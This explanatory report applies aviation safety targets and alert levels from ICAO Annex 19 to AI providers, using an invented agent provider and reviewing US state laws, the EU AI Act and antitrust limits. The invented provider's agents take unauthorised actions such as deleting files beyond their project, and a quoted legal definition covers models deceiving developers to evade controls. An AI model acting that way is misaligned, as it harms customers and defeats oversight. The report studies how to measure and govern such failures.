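# Setting safety performance targets and alert levels for AI systems

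## What safety targets and alert levels are

A safety performance target is the value that a safety measure should reach over a stated period, such as fewer than 64 runway excursions per million aircraft movements in 2020. An alert level is a preset value of the same measure that triggers a review or other action when crossed. In civil aviation, airlines, airports and the authorities that oversee them choose which rates to track and set targets and alert levels for them. AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or systems and offer them to others, mostly do not do this yet. Their systems now do enough work, and have minor failures often enough, that providers could track failure rates in the same way.

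### ICAO and the force of its standards

The terms come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ICAO has 193 member states, and a Council of 36 of them adopts its technical rules as annexes to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 19 covers safety management. The Council adopted it in 2013 and has amended it twice, most recently on 23 June 2025. The latest changes have applied since 26 November 2026.

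An annex contains standards, which use the verb "shall", and recommended practices, which use "should". States must conform to a standard or tell ICAO how their own rules or practice differ, but ICAO only invites them to report departures from a recommended practice. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the letter that sent the latest changes to governments, standards have "a conditional binding force", meaning that a standard binds a state to the extent that the state has not notified a difference. A state must notify a difference if its rule is stricter or weaker than the standard, if its rule achieves the same end by another method, or if it has no such rule.

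This is softer than ordinary law, since a government can opt out of any standard. But it has to do so in writing, paragraph by paragraph, and ICAO makes the notices available to the other states. Only a majority of states could have stopped the 2025 amendment, by registering disapproval before 4 November 2025, and ICAO counted states that did not reply as not disapproving. ICAO concedes in the same letter that the timeliness of the opt-out notices is "not entirely satisfactory", but it has audited its member states since 1999, so it does not rely only on what they report.

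Each state has to write an annex's standards into its own regulations before they bind airlines, and that can be slow. For the parts of the amendment on measuring safety performance, ICAO expects states and industry to need two to five years to build the skills and find meaningful indicators supported by data.

### Who does what under Annex 19

The annex divides the work between governments and companies. A government runs a state safety programme, the set of laws, policies and activities it uses to manage aviation safety nationally. A service provider runs a safety management system, a set of responsibilities and procedures, laid down in advance, for managing its own risks. Service providers include international airlines, maintenance firms, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports. The 2025 amendment added certified heliports and companies that fly remotely piloted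 aircraft internationally.

The state must require these companies to have a safety management system that is acceptable to the state. The state must also assess the system from time to time and monitor how safely the company performs. That last duty was once only a recommendation, but ICAO has upgraded it to a standard, according to the slides in its *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026). Under a note in the annex, none of this moves responsibility for safe operation from the company to the government.

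A state keeps safety numbers for aviation in the whole country, and a company keeps them for its own operation. Until November 2026, each state had to establish a single "acceptable level of safety performance" (ALoSP). States must now have indicators and, "where appropriate", targets instead.

### Objective, indicator, target, alert level

ICAO now defines a safety objective as "a statement of a desired safety outcome", which need not contain a number. A safety performance indicator is a "metric used to measure and monitor" the safety performance of a state or a provider, including progress towards an objective. The previous edition of ICAO's *Annex 19* defined an indicator as any "data-based parameter" for monitoring and assessing safety performance, with no mention of objectives. A company could therefore satisfy that definition by counting whatever it had data on.

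ICAO's definition of a safety performance target did not change. It is the "planned or intended target for a safety performance indicator over a given period", in line with the safety objectives. The definition is circular, but it adds to the everyday meaning of "target" by requiring a period, so a number with no date attached does not qualify.

Annex 19 does not define alert levels. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the guidance on putting the annex into practice, uses the term "trigger" for an established level of an indicator "that serves to initiate an action required", such as an evaluation or a remedial action. One of the manual's graphs labels these triggers "alert levels". Annex 19 does not require anyone to set one for each indicator.

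The manual is older than the amendment, and ICAO has been slow to replace it. It planned a fifth edition for the end of 2025. Belshaw (2026), in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, told the international federation of air traffic controllers that publication had slipped to the first half of 2026, and that work was under way to have the manual ready before the amendment applied in November. On 28 November 2026, ICAO's page for the manual still showed the 2018 edition, so that edition's account of alert levels is the current one. ICAO's separate new handbook, the *Safety Intelligence Manual*, has taken over and expanded the older manual's material on collecting and analysing data.

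The manual brings the four terms together in an example about runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway. An organisation records 100 excursions per million movements in 2018 and decides that this is too many.

| Term | In the runway example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Halve the rate of runway excursions by 2022 |
| Indicator | Runway excursions per million movements per year |
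| Targets | Below 78 in 2019, below 64 in 2020, below 55 in 2021 |
| Alert level | A line above the target, say 85 in 2020 |

ICAO draws the alert line on a graph without putting a figure on it, so the 85 is only an illustration. The other numbers come from the manual. The 100 excursions per million movements in 2018 are the baseline, the measured performance from which the organisation works out the rest. The million movements are the exposure, or amount of activity. The organisation divides the number of events by the exposure to get a rate, so that an increase in traffic alone does not look like a decline in safety. The targets fall by less each time (22, then 14, then 9) because the organisation expects its early measures to bring the largest gains.

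In the manual's example, the organisation meets its 2019 target. In 2020 it misses the target, and the rate exceeds the alert level in two consecutive reporting periods.

### Why a target is not an alert level

Missing a target and triggering an alert are separate events. A target is a value to reach and an alert level is a value to stay clear of, usually with a gap between them. With the figures above, a rate of 60 in 2020 would meet the target, a rate of 70 would miss it without triggering an alert, and a rate of 90 would both miss it and trigger an alert.

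Rates of 70 and 90 also call for different responses. At 70, the rate is still well below where it started but is improving more slowly than planned, which managers can discuss at their next regular review. At 90, something may have got worse, and someone should find out what soon. A target reflects what an organisation wants and thinks it can achieve, whereas an alert level is usually calculated from the average and scatter of its past figures. An organisation with only a target has no agreed point at which someone must look into a bad month, while one with only an alert level can stay at an unsatisfactory rate for years as long as the rate doesn't rise.

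ICAO describes crossing an alert level as a sign that the activity has moved past a preset limit, so that decision makers can act "or not, depending on the circumstances". It does not prove that anything has failed, because counts also go up and down by chance. An alert caused by chance alone, with no change in the underlying risk, is a false alarm.

### Lagging, precursor and leading indicators

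Lagging indicators measure harmful outcomes that have already happened, such as runway excursions. They are what most people think of as a safety record. ICAO uses the example of birds at an airport to explain what else can be measured.

The lagging indicators in that example are bird strikes and birds sucked into engines. Precursor indicators count minor events that can lead to a serious one, in this case birds near the aircraft that people sight or radar detects. Leading indicators measure the airport's work to keep birds away, such as scaring them off, mowing the grass, controlling crops and choosing where feeding troughs stand. The manual describes a similar chain for runway excursions, from the share of pilots trained in stabilised approaches, through the number of unstabilised approaches per thousand landings, to the excursions themselves.

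ICAO classes precursors as lagging indicators because a radar detection is also an event that has already occurred. It then divides lagging indicators into rare, severe outcomes and frequent, mild ones. A separate name for the frequent ones is still useful because they behave so differently statistically. An airline may have one accident in a year or none, which is too few to show a trend. ICAO warns that an organisation relying on such counts may feel confident when it is "perilously close to an accident". Bird detections are numerous, so a real change shows up much sooner.

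But they are useful only if their link to the serious event holds. Detections will rise if an airport buys a better radar, and birds that never cross a flight path matter little. This problem is worse for leading indicators. Management controls them almost entirely, so they are easy to improve without making the airport safer. An airport can scare birds every hour and still be full of birds. ICAO advises combining the types and, ideally, defining the lagging indicator first and then working backwards, so that each measure of effort or minor trouble is linked to a specific harm.

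### What AI providers have instead

AI providers publish a fair amount about safety, but little of it has this form. Several have a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. These frameworks typically contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer commits to added safeguards, such as the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A capability threshold resembles an alert level in that crossing it starts an action the company chose beforehand. But the company measures what a model can do in tests, often before release, rather than how often something goes wrong once people are using it.

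Providers also publish test results with new models, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. These rates are measured on a set of written test questions, and the rate in ordinary use may be quite different. Some providers also publish rates from real use. Companies rarely make the kind of commitment found in aviation, in which a company names a rate, gives its current value and promises to bring it below a set value by a certain date.

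### An invented provider

Showing how a company could reach such a commitment requires figures, so the worked examples use made-up ones for a fictional AI provider.

The invented provider offers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its agents do 20 million tasks a month, and those tasks are its exposure. An agent takes an unauthorised action, one that nobody has permitted, in about 100 of every million tasks, or about 2,000 times a month. It might, for example, delete files outside the project it is working on. The provider also has about 8 serious incidents a month, or 0.4 per million tasks, in which a customer or an outsider suffers real harm, such as the loss of important data or money. It has had no catastrophe so far.

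The serious incidents are a lagging indicator. The unauthorised actions can serve as a precursor if they tend to lead to serious incidents, which the provider would have to check from its own records. The current rates of both are the provider's baseline.

Eight is a small average, so the monthly count will vary noticeably by chance. If incidents arise independently and the risk stays the same, months with 5 or 11 are ordinary. A manager who asked for a review whenever the count reached 10 would get one in more than a quarter of all months, and every one would be a false alarm. The provider has had no catastrophes, so it has no measured rate of them to start from.

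## Deciding between one overall level and separate targets

An organisation with several safety indicators has to decide whether to combine them into one overall verdict or judge each separately. The old ALoSP was, at least formally, a single verdict. ICAO dropped it because states struggled with it, and an AI provider would face many of the same problems.

### What ALoSP asked of states

A training course by ICAO (2015) described ALoSP as "the overall level of safety" that a state seeks to attain. ICAO's 2018 manual is less clear that there is a single level. It treats ALoSP as an agreement among a state's aviation authorities about what they expect of the whole system, expressed through a set of indicators and targets. Some indicators cover accidents, incidents and other operational risks, while others cover safety work, such as how many of ICAO's standards the state has put into practice.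 Senior managers agree to the indicators and targets and review them from time to time.

The manual gives no rule for deciding whether a state has reached its ALoSP. If a state misses a target, ICAO suggests finding out why. The target may have been unrealistic, the measures may have been wrong, the money may have gone to other priorities, or a new risk may have appeared. Managers then decide whether the improvement is good enough despite the missed target, so a state could miss several targets and still call its safety acceptable.

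ICAO had also softened its definition of ALoSP. The previous edition of the manual defined it as a "minimum level", which a state can fall below. The 2018 edition defined it as a level that the authorities have agreed to achieve, which sounds more like an aim.

A sample acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP) from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), a group of aviation regulators, sets several targets without a formula to combine them. Its fictitious state wants to cut take-offs with wrong data in the flight computer from 150 a year to 100, reduce in-flight fires by a quarter from the current 10 a year, and raise its compliance with ICAO's rules from 65% to 85%. Instead of a total, the table has a note that management will decide in which areas the state has achieved its ALoSP, so the ALoSP is in effect a set of separate targets.

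### A score of 57.8%

Some officials did calculate a total. Teo (2015), of Singapore's civil aviation authority, taught a scoring method in *Safety Performance Measurement* at an Asia-Pacific workshop in April 2015. At the end of the year, the state checks whether each indicator stayed clear of its alert level and whether it met its target. An indicator of accidents or serious incidents earns 4 points for avoiding an alert and 3 for meeting the target. An indicator of less serious matters, such as audit findings, earns 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. The state then divides its total points by the maximum possible.

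The worked example has 11 indicators. The three high-consequence ones cover airlines, airports and air traffic services.

| Type of indicator | Number | Points for alerts avoided | Points for targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 3 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 9 |
| Lower-consequence | 8 | 12 of 16 | 3 of 8 |
| All | 11 | 20 of 28 | 6 of 17 |

The state scored 26 out of 45 points, or 57.8%. A score of 100% would mean that it had met every target and had no alerts. Teo then asked the participants whether 60% could be the ALoSP for the next period.

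The method is simple and produces a level that a state can pass or fail. The state in this example needs 27 points, which is 60% of 45, and is one point short. It can get that point by meeting any one of the five lower-consequence targets it missed, such as inspecting at least half of the foreign airlines that fly in. Serious incidents in air traffic services have also breached their alert level and missed their target, but the state could reach its acceptable level by inspecting a few more foreign airlines and doing nothing about those incidents.

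Much worse years would also pass. The state loses 7 points when an indicator of accidents or serious incidents fails both questions. If two of the three such indicators failed both and everything else went perfectly, the state would still have 31 points, or 69%, which is comfortably above the line. That could happen in a year when, for example, airline accidents and serious air traffic incidents had both risen far enough to breach their alert levels.

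This happens partly because there are so many minor indicators. Each carries little weight, but the eight together are worth 24 points, while the three serious ones are worth only 21. An authority could raise its score just by adding indicators on which it expects to do well. The yes-or-no questions also don't measure how far a state missed its target. A state whose accident rate fell by 4% when the target was 5% loses the same 3 points as one whose rate went up slightly.

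Giving accidents more weight would help with the worst of this. But someone would then have to decide how many bad audits equal one accident, and they can't work that out from safety data.

### The questions states raised in 2018

Three years after the workshop, Singapore and other states told ICAO that they found the purpose of ALoSP clear enough but did not know how to put it into practice. They made the complaint in *Challenges with the Implementation of the Concept of Acceptable Level of Safety* (2018), working paper 116 at ICAO's Air Navigation Conference in Montréal. Its other sponsors included Australia, Brazil, Canada, South Africa, the EU's member states and the international federation of air traffic controllers.

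The sponsors' difficulty started with the word "acceptable". It implies that a country's safety is either acceptable or unacceptable, so the state needs a test to tell which. The sponsors could see how to do this for a single indicator. For the whole system, they asked whether one missed target would be enough to fail, and if not, how many would. They also asked whether a few critical indicators should stand for all the rest, how a state should weight them, and whether it could excuse a bad result outside its control.

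Deciding how many misses to allow is hard because some misses are bad luck. Suppose a state has 11 targets and has done everything it planned, but still has a 5% chance of missing each target by bad luck. If these chances are independent and a single miss makes the system unacceptable, the state will fail in 43% of years (1 − 0.95¹¹). With only three critical targets, it will fail in 14% of years. Allowing two or three misses out of 11 would make undeserved failures rare, but the state could then miss its accident-rate target and still pass.

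Some states had avoided the problem by using one indicator of the worst outcomes, the number of accidents or deaths. According to working paper 116, they then found it politically sensitive to state an "acceptable" accident rate. A minister who publishes an acceptable number of deaths seems to be telling the public how many people may die, even though every government that allows flying already accepts some risk of death.

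Other states had their managers periodically review all the indicators and make a judgement, much as in SM ICG's sample. The sponsors acknowledged that this gave a state a way to manage its level of safety but did not establish what level was acceptable. They suggested that ICAO might stop using the word "acceptable", and asked it to review the whole concept. ICAO's *Report of Committee B to the Conference on Agenda Item 6* (2018) recorded "strong support" for a review and recommended one.

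### How far European states had got

EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, sent a questionnaire to its 41 member states in December 2016 and received 26 complete replies. Only 42% of the states that replied said they had fully established an ALoSP, while 27% said they had partly done so and 31% said they had not.

The researchers then checked these answers against published state safety programmes and ICAO data, and used the same sources to add some states that had not replied. Of the resulting 35 states, 20% had ALoSP fully in place, 40% had it partly in place and 40% did not have it. Eleven states had claimed a full ALoSP, but the researchers found only seven that had one, so at least four of the claims were not confirmed.

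The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, though it depends on expert judgement and on what states had made public. The EU's aviation safety agency had also found on its visits that states were too optimistic about their safety programmes. The least advanced item on those visits, at 10%, was setting targets and alert levels for every part of aviation.

In a EUROCONTROL survey, 83% of states reported difficulty defining targets, 79% reported difficulty choosing indicators, and 46% cited a lack of past data. The number of indicators in a state's programme ranged from 0 to 75. None of the 11 states with ten or fewer airlines, airports and air traffic providers had a full acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP), although the researchers had expected states with complicated aviation systems to have the most trouble.

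The survey shows that states found individual targets hard to set, which is not in itself evidence against an overall level. A state that cannot set a target for runway excursions has the same problem whether or not it later combines that target with others. EUROCONTROL wanted a common European approach and better guidance, and did not conclude that ICAO should abandon ALoSP. The objection to combining targets comes from the 2018 working paper, whose questions would remain even if states had set every target.

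### What Amendment 2 put in its place

ICAO consulted governments on new wording in April 2023, two years before it adopted Amendment 2. In its letter, ICAO explained that it had replaced ALoSP because states had difficulty establishing one. The new standard requires states to have safety performance indicators, "supported by qualitative means as needed", and targets "where appropriate". States must use these to monitor the safety of their aviation system and progress towards their safety objectives. Having such objectives was previously a recommendation but is now also a standard.

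A state therefore has to say what it wants to achieve and show its progress, but no longer has to say whether its aviation system as a whole is acceptable. "Qualitative means" allows for objectives that cannot be measured numerically, such as a better safety culture, for which expert assessment may be more informative than a rate.

*Acceptable Level of Safety Performance (AloSP)* (2021), a guidance document by experts from EU member states, argues that one aggregate level is a poor management tool because it does not show where the weakness is. A major risk can grow in one sector while another sector does well, and the total may not change. A state that misses one of several separate targets knows which problem to work on. The document also points out that what the public finds acceptable changes over time, and that a state might treat reaching the overall level as a reason to stop improving.

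These are good arguments, and the scoring example supports the first. But the new standard, unlike the old one, lets a state decide that a target is not "appropriate" for some indicator, and the state then has no target to miss. The wording that the EU experts expected in 2021 did not mention targets, so the final text is firmer than it might have been. Still, Annex 19 leaves it to ICAO's manual to explain when a target is appropriate, and the current edition was written for ALoSP.

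ICAO has also kept the idea of an acceptable level of safety. Annex 19 still defines safety as the state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". Governments must manage aviation to that standard, but nobody has to write down what it is. EU law instead requires the European Plan for Aviation Safety to specify an overall level of safety performance for the Union. That level is a non-binding ambition, and the law does not call it "acceptable".

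### What an overall level does well

The best reason to have an overall level is public accountability. Under the 2018 manual, ALoSP was supposed to show people inside and outside the aviation system how the state was managing safety. Few people will read 75 indicators, but anyone can ask whether the government reached the level it promised.

An overall level should also make it harder for an authority to hide poor results, because the authority must give one answer for the whole system. With separate targets, it may follow dozens of rates, and some will improve every year, if only by chance. It can put those at the front of its annual report and say little about the others.

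With a score of the kind taught in 2015, the authority no longer picks which results to show, but a good result on foreign inspections can still offset a bad one on air traffic incidents. A reader could see this in the full list of indicators but not in a single percentage.

An authority becomes accountable by publicly committing, before the results come in, to targets it could miss. It can do this without adding indicators together. A state could choose the two or three outcomes that matter most, set a target for each, and announce in advance that missing any one makes the year a failure. It would sometimes fail through bad luck, as in the 14% of years above, but it could not make up for accidents with audits. Amendment 2 allows a state to set separate targets in this way but does not require it.

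### The same choice for an AI provider

The harms an AI provider can cause vary even more than those an aviation system can cause. They range from bad advice, such as an agent recommending software that does not suit the customer, to catastrophe, such as an agent helping to shut down a power grid.

Suppose the invented provider uses a single harm index that counts 1 point for each unauthorised action and 100 points for each serious incident. With 2,000 unauthorised actions and 8 serious incidents a month, the index is 2,800. Now suppose that serious incidents double to 16, while a software fix cuts unauthorised actions to 1,200. The index is still 2,800 (1,200 + 1,600), so the provider can report that safety has held steady even though there are twice as many serious incidents.

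The index does not work for catastrophes. The provider has had none, so they add nothing to the total, whatever their weight. It could use an estimated probability instead. If a catastrophe counts for 10 million points, and staff estimates of the chance of one range from one in a million to one in a thousand per month, the expected contribution is between 10 and 10,000 points, and the index is between 2,810 and 12,800. The choice of estimate can therefore change the index by more than the 2,800 points that come from everything the provider has measured.

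The argument against one combined number is stronger for AI than it was for aviation, but so is the worry that good indicators will distract from bad ones. A government usually measures an industry it supervises, whereas an AI provider measures a product it sells, so it has an incentive to publish the rates that are falling. A list of separate indicators with targets "where appropriate" would make this easier, and customers may not know which indicators matter. Outside approval of the targets could help, but it does little good if the provider can choose afterwards which results to publicize.

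The invented provider would do better to keep the harms apart and make a different kind of commitment for each:

| Harm | What the provider knows now | What it could commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | No measured rate | An indicator, and a target once it has a baseline |
| Unauthorised actions | About 100 per million tasks | An indicator and a target |
| Serious incidents | About 0.4 per million tasks | An indicator and a target that no other result can offset |
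| Catastrophe | None so far | A published expert judgement, with reasons |

The provider should publish this list before the period starts and report on every item at the end, including those that went badly. A provider that misses its target for serious incidents would then have to say that it had failed for the year, however much its agents' advice had improved.

The provider can also avoid the minister's problem with the word "acceptable" by setting a target for improvement. If it announced that 8 serious incidents a month were acceptable, customers would reasonably ask which of them would be affected. A target of fewer than 8 by a stated date gives the public the same information about the current level without calling the remaining incidents acceptable. The target does not settle how many serious incidents would be too many for the provider to keep operating. ICAO's member states never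 agreed on this for aviation, and a provider that only sets targets for improvement can put off deciding it indefinitely.

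## Deciding who sets the numbers

AI providers can set their own safety targets today, and in most places nobody can reject them as too lax. An airline proposes its own indicators and targets, but the state monitors the results and must be satisfied with how the airline manages safety. In European air traffic control, the targets are binding, and the European Commission can reject those a country proposes.

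### How aviation divides the job

Companies propose the numbers because they run the operation. States can monitor operational risks and write rules to reduce them but generally can't control them directly, according to SM ICG's *Guidance for Comprehensive Safety Performance Management in a State Safety Programme* (2019). An airline knows how many unstabilised approaches its crews flew last month and what it would take to halve them. The authority knows less about any one airline but can compare all of them, so it is more likely to notice when one has chosen an easy target.

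Annex 19 used to recommend that states ensure that companies' indicators and targets were "acceptable to the State". Amendment 2 deleted this recommendation and gave its number, 3.3.2.2, to the next paragraph. Under a weaker recommendation that now appears elsewhere, states should ensure that companies' ways of measuring safety "consider" the state's own measurement, "where appropriate". ICAO published the third edition of the annex in November 2025, after the amendment took effect. The letter to governments gives no reason for the deletion, and the slides ICAO showed regulators in Cairo in June 2026 do not mention it.

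The amendment also appears to drop a standard that required a company to check its performance against its own indicators and targets. A company must now have "means to" measure its safety performance, its progress towards its objectives and whether its risk controls work. Indicators and targets are mentioned only in a note to this requirement, and notes are not binding.

An authority that dislikes an airline's target can still object in some ways. It could refuse to accept the airline's whole safety management system if the airline set a target worse than its current performance. It must now also have a policy on when companies may deal with safety events internally, which was previously only a recommendation. A government's own law can go further and require approval of each target. *Acceptable Level of Safety Performance*, the EU experts' guidance of 2021, told member states that companies'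 numbers should be acceptable to the state and consistent with the state's own. The amendment doesn't stop states from continuing to follow that guidance.

So the deletion matters less than it might seem, especially as the old text was never binding. But an authority can no longer cite an international text to argue that a number is unacceptable. It has to show that a poor number is evidence of a poor system, which is harder when the rest of the airline's paperwork is in order.

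### Binding targets in European air traffic control

The EU is stricter with the organisations that provide air traffic services. The Commission sets Union-wide targets for five years at a time. Each member state then drafts a plan with local targets, and the Commission checks whether these are consistent with its own. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) sets the current targets, for 2025 to 2029.

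| Area | What the target measures | 2025 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Extra distance flown, compared with the shortest route | 2.80% | 2.66% |
| Capacity | Average en route delay per flight due to air traffic services | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Cost | Yearly change in the cost per unit of service | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| Safety | Grade for the management of safety, from A up to D | No Union-wide figure | C, or D for managing risks |

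The safety target therefore measures how well an organisation manages safety, rather than its accident rate. It has five parts. By the end of 2029, each provider needs at least a C for its safety culture, its policy and objectives, its safety assurance and its safety promotion, and a D for its management of risks. The EU's aviation safety agency sets the requirements for each grade and made them stricter for this period, so the grades cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. Member states also monitor the rate of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be, but the scheme sets no binding target for that rate.

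The scheme also has "alert thresholds", but they work differently from the alert levels in ICAO's manual. If a year's traffic is at least 10% above or below the forecast, a member state may ask to revise its targets. Crossing the threshold can therefore lead to an easier target rather than a review.

To set these numbers, the Commission took advice from an expert Performance Review Body, published ranges for each target and consulted the industry in late 2023. A committee of member states then gave a negative opinion on the draft. An appeal committee gave no opinion, and the Commission adopted the decision.

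The European Commission has also used its power to check national plans. In May 2025 it found Portugal's safety targets consistent with the Union's (European Commission, 2025). In the same month, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1040* (European Commission, 2025) found targets in other states' plans inconsistent. Two years earlier, the Commission had issued a decision on corrective measures by Belgium and Luxembourg. These plans cover all four areas, so a plan can be rejected without containing a lax safety target. But the Commission can reject a target, and the state then has to change it.

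An AI regulator could copy the scheme by setting a binding target for a company's safety management grade and monitoring the rate of serious incidents without limiting it. That would be easier to agree on than a limit on incidents, since a company controls its own procedures and can't blame bad luck for a poor grade. But as with any leading indicator, a company could rise from B to D while its agents harmed more customers every month.

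### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the companies that build the most advanced AI models, which all three laws call "developers". California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a frontier safety framework. New York and California require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

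Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, they have 72 hours to report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Officials would learn little about ordinary failure rates from these reports. Under New York's definition, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets it out, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. If nobody is hurt in the invented provider's 8 serious incidents a month and none of them points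 to a catastrophe, the provider has nothing to report. Most of its 2,000 unauthorised actions a month would also go unreported, so officials would not have the figures to judge whether its targets were reasonable.

In California, nobody can impose numerical targets or alert levels on a developer or reject the ones it chooses. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. This gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments. A developer can be fined for having 9 serious incidents in a month if it promised to keep them below 6, but it is hard to prove that it broke a promise to "monitor incidents closely." The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

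New York comes closer to letting a regulator set the numbers. Its law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The amended act gives the department "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the department's rules must implement the act, which is mostly about what developers disclose. A rule requiring developers to report incidents per million tasks in a common format would probably fit, but a rule capping that rate would be much easier to challenge in court, because the act leaves developers to define their own thresholds.

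Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws in California, New York and the EU generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results, while Illinois also requires independent verification. Under the Illinois law, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

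A compliance audit can show that a developer broke its promises, but it does not assess whether the promises were any good. Suppose the invented provider's framework committed it to a review whenever serious incidents passed 100 in a month. The provider has 8 a month, so even a tenfold rise would not trigger a review, and an auditor could still confirm that it had followed its framework perfectly.

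### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of the largest models, which count as posing "systemic risk", must test them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

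The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, spells out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. The Code's deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

| Serious incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
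| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The last row could cover some of the invented provider's 8 monthly incidents, if the provider offered a model of this kind and the losses were large enough. The AI Office can also ask a provider for documents and evaluate a model itself, so it could obtain the rest of the data when it had grounds to look.

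Under the Code, providers write their own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable and must justify them to the AI Office. The Commission cannot simply replace a company's figure with a stricter one. But if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois.

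The Commission can therefore reject a number indirectly, by finding that the provider has not done enough about the risk behind it. Imposing a number is harder. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is to aim for codes that contain "key performance indicators as appropriate", which is close to a request for targets, but the Code does not set a common incident rate. A revision could set one, but only for systemic risks, which would probably exclude bad advice about software or the accidental loss of one customer's files.

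### The leaked federal bill

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

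A court test of that kind would not work for setting targets. If the hypothetical provider's serious incidents doubled from 8 to 16 a month, nobody could plausibly call it an imminent catastrophe, so the government would have no say. If evaluators did not need licences, a provider could also look for a lenient one.

The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Among the powers in the three state laws, only New York's power to make rules might develop into a power to set the numbers. If a federal law removed that power and replaced it with only a court test, providers would be freer than they are now.

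| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Can anyone impose a number? | Can anyone reject one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Probably not, though the office can make rules | Not directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly in force from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | No | No, auditors check compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 | Not at present | Indirectly, for systemic risks |
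| Leaked federal bill | Draft | No | Only in court, for an imminent catastrophe |

### Rivals agreeing on a limit

Providers could set the targets themselves. They have all the data and know the systems best, but each has a reason to choose a target it can easily meet. A company with a strict target may also lose customers to rivals that release products faster. A common limit would solve that problem but might break the law.

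American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the problem.

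Antitrust law is already a practical concern for AI companies. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

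Altman is right about some of this work. Providers can agree on what counts as an unauthorised action, or on measuring incidents per task rather than per customer, without limiting what any of them sells. Each can then choose and publish its own target. An agreement to withdraw any agent with more than 0.4 serious incidents per million tasks is riskier, because it could take products off the market. If plaintiffs are willing to sue over public statements, they would surely sue over a signed agreement of this kind.

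Amodei's waiver would help with that second kind of agreement, but companies allowed to agree on a safety limit might choose one that is easy for them to meet, or one that a smaller competitor can't afford to meet. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice for definitions and counting methods. A public authority could hear from all the companies and then set the limit, so they would not have to agree on one among themselves.

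### Government institutes

The American and British governments both have institutes that test advanced models and know more about AI than most regulators do. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency. The British one is the AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department. Neither government gave its institute regulatory powers, and the institutes test companies' models by agreement.

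An institute that relies on companies to grant access to their models voluntarily is suited to giving technical advice. It could examine a provider's incident records and say publicly whether the provider's target looked too easy, but it could not make the provider change the target. If it criticised companies too freely, it might find it harder to get access to the next model, so its published opinions would be more credible if a law guaranteed that access.

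### Standards bodies

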